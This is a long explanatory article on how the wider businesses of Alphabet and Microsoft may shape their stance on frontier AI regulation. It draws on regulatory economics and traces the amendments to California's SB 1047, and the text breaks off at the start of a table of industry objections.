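# Google and Microsoft in the debate over frontier AI rules

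## Two companies with many businesses, and the rules in dispute

Google and Microsoft are American technology companies that build or sell some of the most capable artificial intelligence models in the world. Google, owned by Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, and Microsoft earns most of its money from business software and cloud computing (renting out computers and software over the internet). Since 2023, both have taken part in the debate over frontier rules, which are laws and other binding requirements for developers of the most capable models. These rules are a response to the severe harm such models might do, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Microsoft asked for federal licences in 2023, while Google opposed a California bill in 2024 and published a plan for a regulator in June 2026. Their main American rivals in AI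 models, OpenAI and Anthropic, are younger companies that earn their money mainly by selling the models themselves.

### Terms

A frontier model, such as the strongest model behind the ChatGPT app, is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computing that went into training as a stand-in. California sets its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25, a threshold ten times lower, which therefore covers more models. No frontier rule covers small models like the one that predicts the next word on a phone keyboard.

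A developer trains the model, as Anthropic trains Claude. European law uses the word "provider" for much the same role. A deployer builds a model into a product or uses it in its own work, such as a bank that uses Claude to run the chat window on its website. One company can be both. Google trains its Gemini models and uses them in its search engine. Microsoft trains some models of its own and has also built OpenAI's models into Copilot, the assistant in Word and Excel.

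A pure model developer earns most of its revenue from its own AI models. Anthropic is the clearest example. It sells monthly subscriptions to Claude, charges business customers such as software firms by the amount of text its models process, and has little else to sell. Usage fees bring in most of its revenue and subscriptions a smaller part, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft are diversified firms, for which AI models are one of several large lines of business.

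The difference between pure model developers and companies with many businesses is one of degree, and OpenAI has moved slightly toward the second kind. It began to show advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August that business was on course for $1 billion a year. OpenAI still counts as a pure model developer, because advertising supplies perhaps a fortieth of its total revenue, which is now about $10 billion a quarter, and the advertisements have an audience only because people come to use the model.

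### What the companies sell

The table covers July to September 2026, the latest quarter for which all four companies' figures are available. Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before tax, interest and gains or losses on investments. Leaving out investments matters a lot for Alphabet, which owns shares in other technology companies. Its operating profit rose 30% from a year earlier, but its net income fell 24%, mainly because those shares lost $8.66 billion in value, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

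| July–September 2026, billions of dollars | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet, total** | 127.6 | 40.6 |
| Google Services (search, YouTube, other advertising, subscriptions, devices) | 96.3 | about 39.2 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| Other Bets (Waymo's driverless taxis, health care, internet service) | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| Alphabet-level activities (mainly shared AI research) | none | −7.7 |
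| **Microsoft, total** | 92.3 | 45.9 |
| Agents and Infra (Azure cloud, Microsoft 365, server software) | 76.8 | 40.6 |
| Devices and Consumer (Windows, Xbox, search advertising) | 15.5 | about 5.4 |
| **Anthropic** | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| **OpenAI** | about 10 | −10.9, before $2.6 billion of stock pay |

The figures for Alphabet's smaller lines come from AlphaSense's *Alphabet Inc Earnings*, a summary of the quarter's results, and the profit of Google Services is the total minus the other lines. Microsoft's revenue figures come from its *FY27 Q1* release (its financial year starts in July). *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the operating profit of the larger segment, and the smaller segment's profit is also calculated by subtraction.

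Alphabet still earns most of its revenue from advertising, with ads on Search, YouTube and other people's websites bringing in about $82 billion in the quarter, or 64% of the total. But Google Services, which includes advertising, supplied 89% of revenue in 2023, based on figures in Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, and now supplies about 75%. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $1.7 billion in all of 2023 and $11.1 billion in this quarter alone. AlphaSense attributes the growth to AI infrastructure and AI services, along with the ordinary cloud business and sales of Google's own AI chips.

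Microsoft's largest product line is Azure, its cloud platform, with $33.2 billion of revenue in the quarter, a little over a third of the company's total. Azure rents computing power to other firms, including AI developers, and sells access to models. The rest of the larger segment is mostly subscriptions to Microsoft 365, the package that contains Word, Excel and Outlook. Revenue from Windows and devices, once central to the company, fell 22%.

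Neither company reports a profit or loss from frontier models, though Alphabet comes closer. Alphabet's *Item 1. Business*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes a central unit that does some of the company's AI research and develops the frontier models that serve its businesses. The unit's costs are reported under "Alphabet-level activities", but the sales from those models are reported in other places. Some are in Google Cloud, where Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists the developer platform Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise. Others are in subscriptions, which include Google One AI plans and YouTube's paid service, and in search advertising, to the extent that better answers bring more searches. The cost of running the models for users presumably falls on those businesses too. Calculating Google's profit on Gemini would require dividing up all of these sales and costs,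 and nobody outside the company has the figures to do that.

The $7.7 billion loss at Alphabet level is a fair guide to how much the company spends centrally on AI research. It equals about 15% of what Google Services and Google Cloud earned together, so Google pays for its frontier research out of the profits of other products and has a great deal left over. That spending is rising fast. The Alphabet-level loss grew from $9.2 billion in all of 2023 to $16.8 billion in 2025.

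Google Cloud and Alphabet's subscriptions, software platforms and devices together brought in $45 billion, or 35% of Alphabet's revenue. Direct sales of Gemini models must be well below that, since the total includes phones and YouTube subscriptions. The total excludes Gemini's value to the search business, which could be larger than the direct sales and which no published figure isolates.

The same exercise fails for Microsoft. Its new reporting structure, the biggest change since 2015 according to 杨, has only two segments. The one that contains AI also contains most of the company's other business, and it accounts for 83% of revenue and 88% of operating profit. That segment includes both Copilot and the Word subscriptions it is sold with. The accounts show only that Microsoft does not depend on models the way OpenAI does, because Microsoft 365 and the cloud were large and profitable businesses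 before ChatGPT existed.

The pure model developers have simpler and much thinner accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended securities filing of 2 November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity booked years ahead, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total.

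OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its figures come from what it has told investors. Revenue rose nearly 50% on the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) derives the operating loss in its title from figures in the Wall Street Journal, but this "adjusted" loss leaves out some costs. One of them is stock pay, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, puts at $2.6 billion. Including it would bring the loss to about $13.5 billion. The table therefore makes OpenAI's results look better in comparison with Anthropic's than they should.

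The two pure model developers together took in about $27 billion in the quarter, less than Google Cloud alone. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud over the coming years, so part of what it earns from Claude becomes revenue for a competitor. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing.

### The rules in dispute

Six measures run through the debate. Three are state bills or laws, one is European and two are orders from the White House.

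- SB 1047, California. The legislature passed this bill in August 2024. It would have obliged the developer of any model that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, to keep the means of shutting the model down, and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

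- The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025 developers have had to document their models, give technical information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models carry systemic risk must also test for that risk and reduce it, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

- SB 53, California. Newsom signed this narrower law exactly a year after his veto, on 29 September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and keep to it, and must report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office; employees who raise alarms gain legal protection. SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duty of reasonable care are both absent.

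- The federal order against state AI laws. President Donald Trump signed it on 11 December 2025. It instructs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considers onerous. The goal is preemption, meaning that a single federal policy would override the states' rules, though an executive order cannot annul a state statute without help from the courts or Congress.

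- The RAISE Act, New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it later the same month, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to sit closer to SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

- The order on pre-release review. This executive order of June 2026 provides for a review of frontier models before their release. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that declines breaks no law.

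As of December 2026, two of the six put binding duties on frontier developers: the EU's rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August, and SB 53, in force since 1 January. The RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Both executive orders remain in force, but one instructs government departments and the other relies on voluntary participation. SB 1047 never became law, although much of the later argument has been about which parts of it to bring back.

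The two regimes now in force treat a company's other businesses differently. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold all four companies passed long ago (Anthropic took in nearly three times as much in a single quarter of 2025), and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation for any developer. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which includes revenue from products such as search advertising and Word subscriptions. The maximum would be about $12 billion for Alphabet, based on its 2025 revenue of $402.8 billion, and nearly $10 billion for Microsoft, which reported revenue of more than $331 billion for the year to June 2026. For Anthropic, it would be around $1 billion, based on its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

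Such sums don't directly show what rules a company will ask for. A firm with $40 billion of operating profit a quarter can afford a compliance department that would be a noticeable expense for a smaller competitor, which might make it relaxed about strict rules, but it also has far more products that a badly drawn rule could catch. The two groups also differ in legal form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI's operating company has had the same legal form since October 2025, whereas Alphabet and Microsoft are ordinary corporations. If Anthropic backs a law that Google opposes, the cause may be Anthropic's revenue, its founders' convictions or both. This makes it harder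 to tell whether a firm with large other businesses wants different frontier rules from one that mainly sells models.

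## How other lines of business change the value of a rule

A company can gain from a law that costs it money, as long as the law costs its competitors more. Economists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly in airlines, oil refining and trucking. Their work explains much of what a company that only develops models might gain or lose from a frontier rule. A diversified firm also has to count the rule's effect on everything else it sells, and for Alphabet or Microsoft that effect could be larger than the effect on its model business.

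### Why an industry might ask for rules

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, and that rules which merely burden an industry are the exception. Only the state can coerce, and it can use that power to subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, restrict substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fix prices. Stigler thought established firms would prefer a barrier against newcomers to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines and had not let in any new major carrier since its creation in 1938. A government licence to train or release frontier models could have a similar effect if getting it cost more than a newcomer could afford.

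For a firm with several businesses, the government's power over substitutes and complements matters most. In Stigler's illustration, butter producers want less margarine on the market and more bread. He tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where more of the roads had a good surface, and where the railways carried freight over long distances, a trade in which trucks hardly competed with them. Together these factors accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, because it competed with the railway only in the second case.

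Chatbots compete with Google's search engine, roughly as trucks competed with railways, because people now ask chatbots questions that they used to type into a search engine. A rule that slowed down every chatbot would cost Google some sales of Gemini but might protect some of its search advertising. Microsoft's Copilot instead complements Word and Excel, much as bread complements butter, so a rule that made Copilot less useful would make those subscriptions a little harder to sell.

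Stigler overstated his case, and a ProMarket essay written fifty years later lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the argument, in which a rule may improve health or safety and still burden small firms more than large ones. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the Dodd-Frank law of 2010, which was meant to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. The milder version suits frontier rules better. If a large AI company would gain from a rule, that is not evidence that the rule is bad or that the company's stated reasons for supporting it are false.

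Small firms also have political weight. Stigler observed that legislators tend to give them more than their share, as in the American oil import quotas of 1959, which allowed the smallest refineries to import 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Frontier rules also favor small firms. The revenue threshold in SB 53, for example, spares a start-up some costs that Google has to bear. Each such exemption reduces what the large firms could gain from a rule, and a generous enough one would turn the gain into a loss.

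### When a rival's costs are worth raising

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm profits from a cost that falls on itself as well as on others. A firm that raises its competitors' costs gains at once, because they produce less and it can charge more, and it gains even if they all survive. By contrast, a firm that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor, the traditional worry in antitrust law, loses money now in the hope of profits later. Government standards are one way to raise competitors' costs, and Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

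Their model has one dominant firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that accept it. The dominant firm gains if the price goes up by more than its own average cost. In symbols, that condition is

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε_s)) > ΔAC

where ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost. The dominant firm's market share is σ. The elasticity ε measures how sharply customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and ε_s measures how much more the fringe produces. The whole left-hand side is the rise in price if the dominant firm keeps its output the same.

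Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule adds $1 to the fringe's marginal cost, the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and ε_s is 2. The price rises by 50 cents, so the dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If customers were twice as sensitive to the price, it would rise by only 33 cents, and the dominant firm would gain only if its average cost rose by less than that.

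Most of the costs of a frontier rule are fixed. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with every unit a firm sells. A developer pays roughly the same to write a safety framework, or to test a model before release, whether the model has a million users or a billion. In standard theory, a fixed cost does not change the price an existing competitor charges, and it matters only if it leads a firm to leave the market or never enter. A company of Anthropic's present size will not leave over the cost of a safety framework. The large firms would therefore probably gain little from a purely procedural rule, and that gain would come from competitors that never enter. A rule that delayed every release or restricted how people could use a model would come closer to the case Salop and Scheffman described.

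### Firms with more to lose

A rich company can lose more in the same lawsuit than a poor one can. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) starts from the fact that nobody can pay more than they own. A person with $30,000 will treat a judgment of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it can lose at most $100 million.

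Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the firm minimises x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral firm that must pay for any accident it causes, and has assets of y, less than L, minimises x + p(x)y, so it spends less on care than is best for society. The poorer the firm, the less it spends, and below some level of assets it spends nothing.

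The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Shavell shows that some firms whose assets are smaller than the harm will then take proper care, because doing so frees them from liability. His basic model assumes that everyone knows in advance what proper care is. He notes that if a court might disagree with the firm about that, a cautious firm could have a reason to buy liability insurance, since care no longer removes the risk of having to pay.

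A law that lets the state or the victims sue over a catastrophe therefore puts more of Alphabet's money at stake than a start-up's, even if their models are equally dangerous. California's SB 1047, with its duty of reasonable care, would have been such a law if Newsom had not vetoed it. A company in Alphabet's position has a reason to prefer a published list of steps to a general duty, because it can know when it has completed the steps. The pure developers used to differ more from Alphabet in this respect, but Anthropic too has had a great deal to lose since its share offering in November.

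Companies can lose assets through government action as well as lawsuits. A government can cancel a contract, block a merger or bring an antitrust case, and officials who dislike a company's position on AI have more of these options when the company has many businesses.

### A formula and an example

These arguments fit into one line:

**Change in yearly profit = R − C + Σ(d × V) − λA**

- R is the gain from rivals' higher costs, the effect that Salop and Scheffman describe. It can be negative if the rule exempts the rivals.
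- C is the firm's own cost of complying as a developer.
- V is the yearly profit of another line of business, such as search advertising or cloud computing, and d is the proportional change that the rule causes in it. If the rule cuts the profit of the cloud business by 1%, then d is −0.01 for that line. The sign Σ means that the firm works out d × V for each of its other lines and adds up the results.
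- A is the value of the assets exposed to lawsuits or political retaliation, and λ is the added chance, per year, that the rule will cause the firm to lose them. If a rule offers a clear way of avoiding lawsuits, λ could be below zero.

A pure model developer has almost no V, so its result depends on R, C and λA. In the following example, the figures are invented and λ is zero. A rule earns each firm $0.5 billion a year by raising its rivals' costs, and each firm spends $0.1 billion on compliance. The diversified firm also earns $100 billion a year from its other businesses.

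| Invented figures, billions of dollars a year | R − C | d × V | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure model developer | +0.4 | none | +0.4 |
| Diversified firm, other profit falls 0.5% | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Diversified firm, other profit falls 0.4% | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Diversified firm, other profit rises 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

A rule that earns the pure developer $0.4 billion can be worth more than twice as much to the diversified firm, or can leave it worse off if it loses more than 0.4% of its other profit. The $100 billion figure for that other profit is modest compared with the two real companies, since Alphabet and Microsoft are each earning operating profit at a rate of more than $160 billion a year.

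A 0.4% change in profit is too small to forecast for a business that grows by tens of percent a year, so Google's own staff presumably could not say whether a given bill would raise or lower search profits by that much. They can see whether the bill applies to search, to cloud customers or only to the training of models, and a company's position probably depends more on that than on any calculation. The predictions below therefore concern the kinds of duty a rule contains, not its overall strictness.

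If a firm had $100 billion exposed to lawsuits, an added 0.4% chance per year of losing all of it would cost the firm $0.4 billion a year on average, which would cancel the gain in the first row of the table.

The formula treats rivals and customers as separate companies, but Anthropic is both a rival of Google and a large customer of its cloud. A rule that raised Anthropic's costs might help Gemini but leave Anthropic with less to spend on Google's computers, so a loss in d × V would offset part of Google's gain in R. The formula also leaves out conviction. A firm whose founders believe that frontier models are dangerous may back a rule that loses it money, and Anthropic's legal form gives its directors more freedom to do so.

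### Who does the lobbying

A firm with a stake in a rule may still leave the lobbying to others. Hillman, Keim and Schuler (2004), in *Corporate Political Activity*, reviewed the research on why firms try to shape policy, how they organise the effort and what they get out of it. Firm size and the range of a firm's businesses are two influences from that research that are relevant to Google and Microsoft. Brasher and Lowery (2006), in *The corporate context of lobbying activity*, criticised earlier studies for looking almost only at very large corporations and for taking a narrow view of their business context. They used models meant to correct this and still found that both influences matter a great deal.

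The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why firms hold back. A favourable law benefits everybody in a group, including those who did nothing to win it, so each member is tempted to let the others pay (Olson 1965). Olson (2008) illustrates how this depends on the size of the group. If two identical firms make up an industry, each receives half of whatever its lobbying wins and may well find it worth the expense. With ten firms each receives a tenth, and with a million the incentive disappears. Large groups organise only if they can offer members something that outsiders do not get, such as professional certification, or can compel them to join.

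There are few frontier developers, so on Olson's argument they should be able to organize lobbying. He also argued that the member with the most to gain will pay for some lobbying even if nobody else does, which leaves the smaller members no reason to add to it. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". If Alphabet has the most money at stake in frontier rules, it should end up paying for more than its share of the lobbying and Anthropic for less.

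Large firms can also choose between lobbying alone and lobbying through a trade association. *The Structure and Conduct of Corporate Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Tiller, 2000) examines some 800 lobbying contacts on 101 issues at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephones and broadcasting, in the winter of 1997–98. A regulator and a lawyer who had worked on the issues rated each one on factors such as how far the firms' interests agreed and how much secret information a firm would have to reveal. Large firms, defined as those in the Fortune 1000, used associations more often when they shared an interest, and also when outsiders could easily benefit without contributing. A 1% rise in the rating for how easily outsiders could benefit raised the probability of lobbying through an association by 5%. Large firms lobbied alone when working through an association would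 have meant revealing business secrets to competitors. Small firms followed no such pattern.

*Testing theories of lobbying* (Foster, 2021) compares two models in which a firm may have capital in two industries, and a policy lowers costs in one while raising them in the other. In the first model, lobbying means giving politicians something in return for favours, and the firm's expected payment is proportional to (k₁ − k₂)², where k₁ and k₂ are its capital in the two industries. A firm with equal capital in both pays nothing, because its gain in one cancels its loss in the other. In the second model, lobbying means giving politicians information, and the result reverses. Politicians don't believe a firm with capital in only one industry when it says that the policy is good on balance, but they can believe a firm with capital in both if its stakes are balanced enough that it gains only when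 the policy does more good than harm.

Foster then examined North American companies from 1999 to 2020, using nearly 110,000 yearly observations. Companies whose lines of business tend to lobby on the same issues were more likely to lobby and spent more on it. The draft's abstract states the opposite, but its table and discussion show more lobbying, which favours the information model. Ordinary diversification, which ignores whether the businesses share political issues, was associated with more lobbying in comparisons between companies but with less when Foster compared each company with itself over time. Shirodkar, Rajwani and colleagues (2023) found in *Corporate political activity and firm performance* that lobbying was counter-productive for firms with a single line of business and no foreign operations.

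Google and Microsoft sell models, rent out the computers that run them and build them into their own products. A single AI bill may affect all three businesses. The two companies resemble those that lobby more in Foster's data. But his study counts all lobbying, including private lobbying, and cannot show how much a company says in public or on which subject.

### Five predictions

None of this research is about AI companies, so the predictions below are inferences from it and the formula. Each is about a difference between diversified firms and companies that only develop models. If the two groups behave alike, the diversified firms' other businesses probably don't explain their behavior, even if Google and Microsoft act as predicted.

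1. A diversified firm will resist duties on cloud hosts and deployers. A duty on developers reaches it mainly through C, while a duty on hosts or deployers reaches V, where most of its profit is. A requirement to check who is renting large amounts of computing power, for instance, would apply to some of Azure's customers. The prediction fails if Google or Microsoft proposes such duties or accepts them without a fight. One could reply that checks of this sort burden small cloud companies more than large ones, so the large hosts gain an R of their own. That may be true, but if any outcome can be explained in this way afterwards, the prediction is worthless.

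2. It will accept procedural duties that apply to only a few developers. Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents cost a large firm little, do not touch search or Word, and tell it in advance what it must do. Opposition from Google or Microsoft to a bill that did no more than this would count against the prediction. Support would be weak evidence for it, because a pure developer has much the same reasons to agree. Bills that add open-ended liability are a better test, since the formula implies that the diversified firm should drop its support sooner than the pure developer.

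3. It will want one rule across all its markets. Every extra set of rules adds to C, and a firm that has put AI into its search engine, email and office software has more products to adapt each time. It also gains little from a rule in one state. Stigler compared regulating part of a market to unionising part of it, where employers simply hire elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic sell everywhere too and should also prefer uniform rules, so the difference ought to show in what each company would give up to get them. A diversified firm that backed a strong state law while Congress was still considering a federal one would be evidence against the prediction. So would a pure developer that pressed just as hard to have state laws overridden.

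4. It will speak through associations. A company with many businesses already belongs to several of them, shares most of its concerns about deployers and state laws with their other members, and can keep its own name off an unpopular position. De Figueiredo and Tiller's results support this only in part. They compared issues, not companies, so they do not show that a diversified firm uses associations more than an equally large firm with one business. Their finding on secrets also suggests an exception for details of training and security, on which a developer would rather talk to officials alone. The prediction fails if Google and Microsoft argue about frontier rules mostly under their own names, or if OpenAI and Anthropic rely on associations just as much.

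5. It will spend less public effort on frontier rules relative to its size. Public effort here means testimony, open letters, published proposals and disclosed lobbying on the subject. Frontier rules are close to the whole of Anthropic's political agenda, while Google has to share its attention among privacy, competition, copyright, tax and much else. This is the weakest of the five, because the arithmetic favours it from the start. Alphabet's revenue is about seven and a half times Anthropic's, so it could write five times as many letters and still count as the quieter company. Olson's point about unequal partners leads the other way, to a large firm that carries more than its share. The prediction would fail if Google or Microsoft matched the pure developers in proportion to revenue. A fairer measure is the share of each company's own lobbying that goes to frontier rules, and on that measure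 too the diversified firms should come out lower. Either count has to include what the companies pay associations to say for them, or a firm that fits prediction 4 would seem to fit this one as well.

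## California's SB 1047, Google's opposition and Microsoft's part

SB 1047 put most of the duties in these predictions into one state bill: published safety procedures, open-ended liability and checks on cloud customers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a record of the bill's progress, lists ten rounds of amendments before the Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate a day later. Some of the best-known objections concern wording that legislators had removed by then, so it matters which version a critic meant.

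### A certificate before training

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the committee's members, describes the 20 March version of SB 1047. That version covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and any other model that would probably perform as well on common benchmarks. Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". This was an ability that made it much easier to cause mass deaths with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes that the model committed on its own. The developer also had to allow for changes that outside experts might later make to the model.

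A developer that could rule all this out certified so under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise it had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol, test the model after training and be able to shut it down. Developers sent the certificates to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

On 26 March a coalition of business associations under the state's chamber of commerce, including the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), sent its first letter against the bill. The coalition said developers faced a catch-22 because they have to train a model in order to test it, and so could not make the determination in time. In May the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) joined the coalition in repeating its opposition to a later version, and the Senate approved the bill that month by 32 votes to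 1.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted the industry's complaint and removed the advance certificate from the bill. Its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), quotes the complaint at length. But the committee also saw little sense in exempting any model of that size, so it broadened the bill to require every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess the risks.

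By June the bill applied only if the computing for a model also cost more than $100 million. The committee noted that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations. The June text required outside audits from 2028, while the earlier text had only set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. It also narrowed the shutdown duty, so that a developer had to be able to stop only the copies under its own control. This addressed a concern of open-weight developers, who cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded.

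The committee had its own doubts about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new one. Below that threshold the original developer stayed responsible, and the committee wrote that it was not clear this was possible. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's own guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to begin changing a model's behaviour. By those figures, someone could alter a model using about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used, which would fall far below the threshold. The committee responded by letting the state change the threshold starting in 2027.

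### The text that reached the governor

In August, the bill cleared the Assembly Appropriations Committee with further amendments that Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) describes as significant. Legislators dropped the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. Developers would instead send a signed statement to the attorney general, and the existing Government Operations Agency would write the detailed rules, subject to approval by a new nine-member board.

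The standard of conduct also changed. The June version required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final text instead required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model, the ordinary test for negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in the spring that California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Victims of a careless AI developer could therefore probably have sued without SB 1047. The bill added a description of what care involved, let the attorney general act on an imminent threat, and set penalties.

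The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version sent to Newsom, kept the thresholds for computing and cost and added a $10 million minimum to the threshold for fine-tuning. From 2027 the state could change the computing figures, but the dollar amounts could rise only with inflation unless the legislature passed a new law. Developers would calculate the cost in dollars from average market prices for cloud computing, so as computing got cheaper, a model of a given size could fall outside the bill without becoming any safer.

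Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything other than training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. After release, it had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, and a senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance every year.

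The final bill would have started audits in 2026, two years earlier than the June version, but it weakened them somewhat. The June version barred developers from releasing a model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor, while the final bill required only a yearly audit and a published report. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of the developer's duties, including reasonable care, which goes further than a procedural audit that checks only whether a company followed its own process.

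The bill's shutdown duty covered a model, its training and every derivative the developer controlled, including copies "combined with other software". If a future Gemini model had crossed the threshold, Google would have needed the means to stop it in search, Gmail and its cloud platform as well as in the Gemini app. A developer that only sold access to a model would have had far fewer products to shut down. The bill did require developers to consider whether a shutdown might itself disrupt critical infrastructure.

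If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, small sums for Alphabet. Damages mattered more, because the bill did not cap them and allowed punitive damages. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a company could follow its published plan in full and still lose in court.

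Two other liability clauses in SB 1047 would have affected companies with many businesses. One voided any contract term that shifted the developer's liability to a customer, so neither Google nor Microsoft could have protected itself through the terms on which it sells models in the cloud. The other required courts to hold affiliates jointly liable if a group had structured itself to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would frustrate recovery. Alphabet therefore could not have limited its losses by placing Gemini in a thinly funded subsidiary, as Shavell's electricity company does.

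The bill also set duties for cloud companies and anyone else who ran a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer rented enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it meant to train such a model, keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's machines. Civil fines were $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and at most $10 million for a related series, or about two days of Google Cloud's 2023 operating profit.

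The March and June versions of the bill required developers and cluster operators to publish uniform price schedules and barred them from discriminating unlawfully between customers on price or access. These rules would have been awkward for Google Cloud and Azure, which negotiate prices with their largest customers. The final text dropped them, and its section numbers skip from 22604 to 22606.

### Google's letter and its allies' objections

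Google wrote to lawmakers opposing SB 1047. The company claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, a news report from mid-August 2024. The letter predates the bill's August amendments. No public copy of it has turned up, so it is unclear which provisions Google singled out.

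The closest substitute is the coalition's letter of 26 March, signed by CCIA, of which Google was a member. The table lists the coalition's main objections, the Google business that each disputed provision would have affected, and the outcome. The matches to Google's businesses are inferred from the text of the bill, since the coalition did not write about Google.

| Objection, March 2024 | Provision | Google business affected | Outcome in the final text |
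|---|---|---|---|
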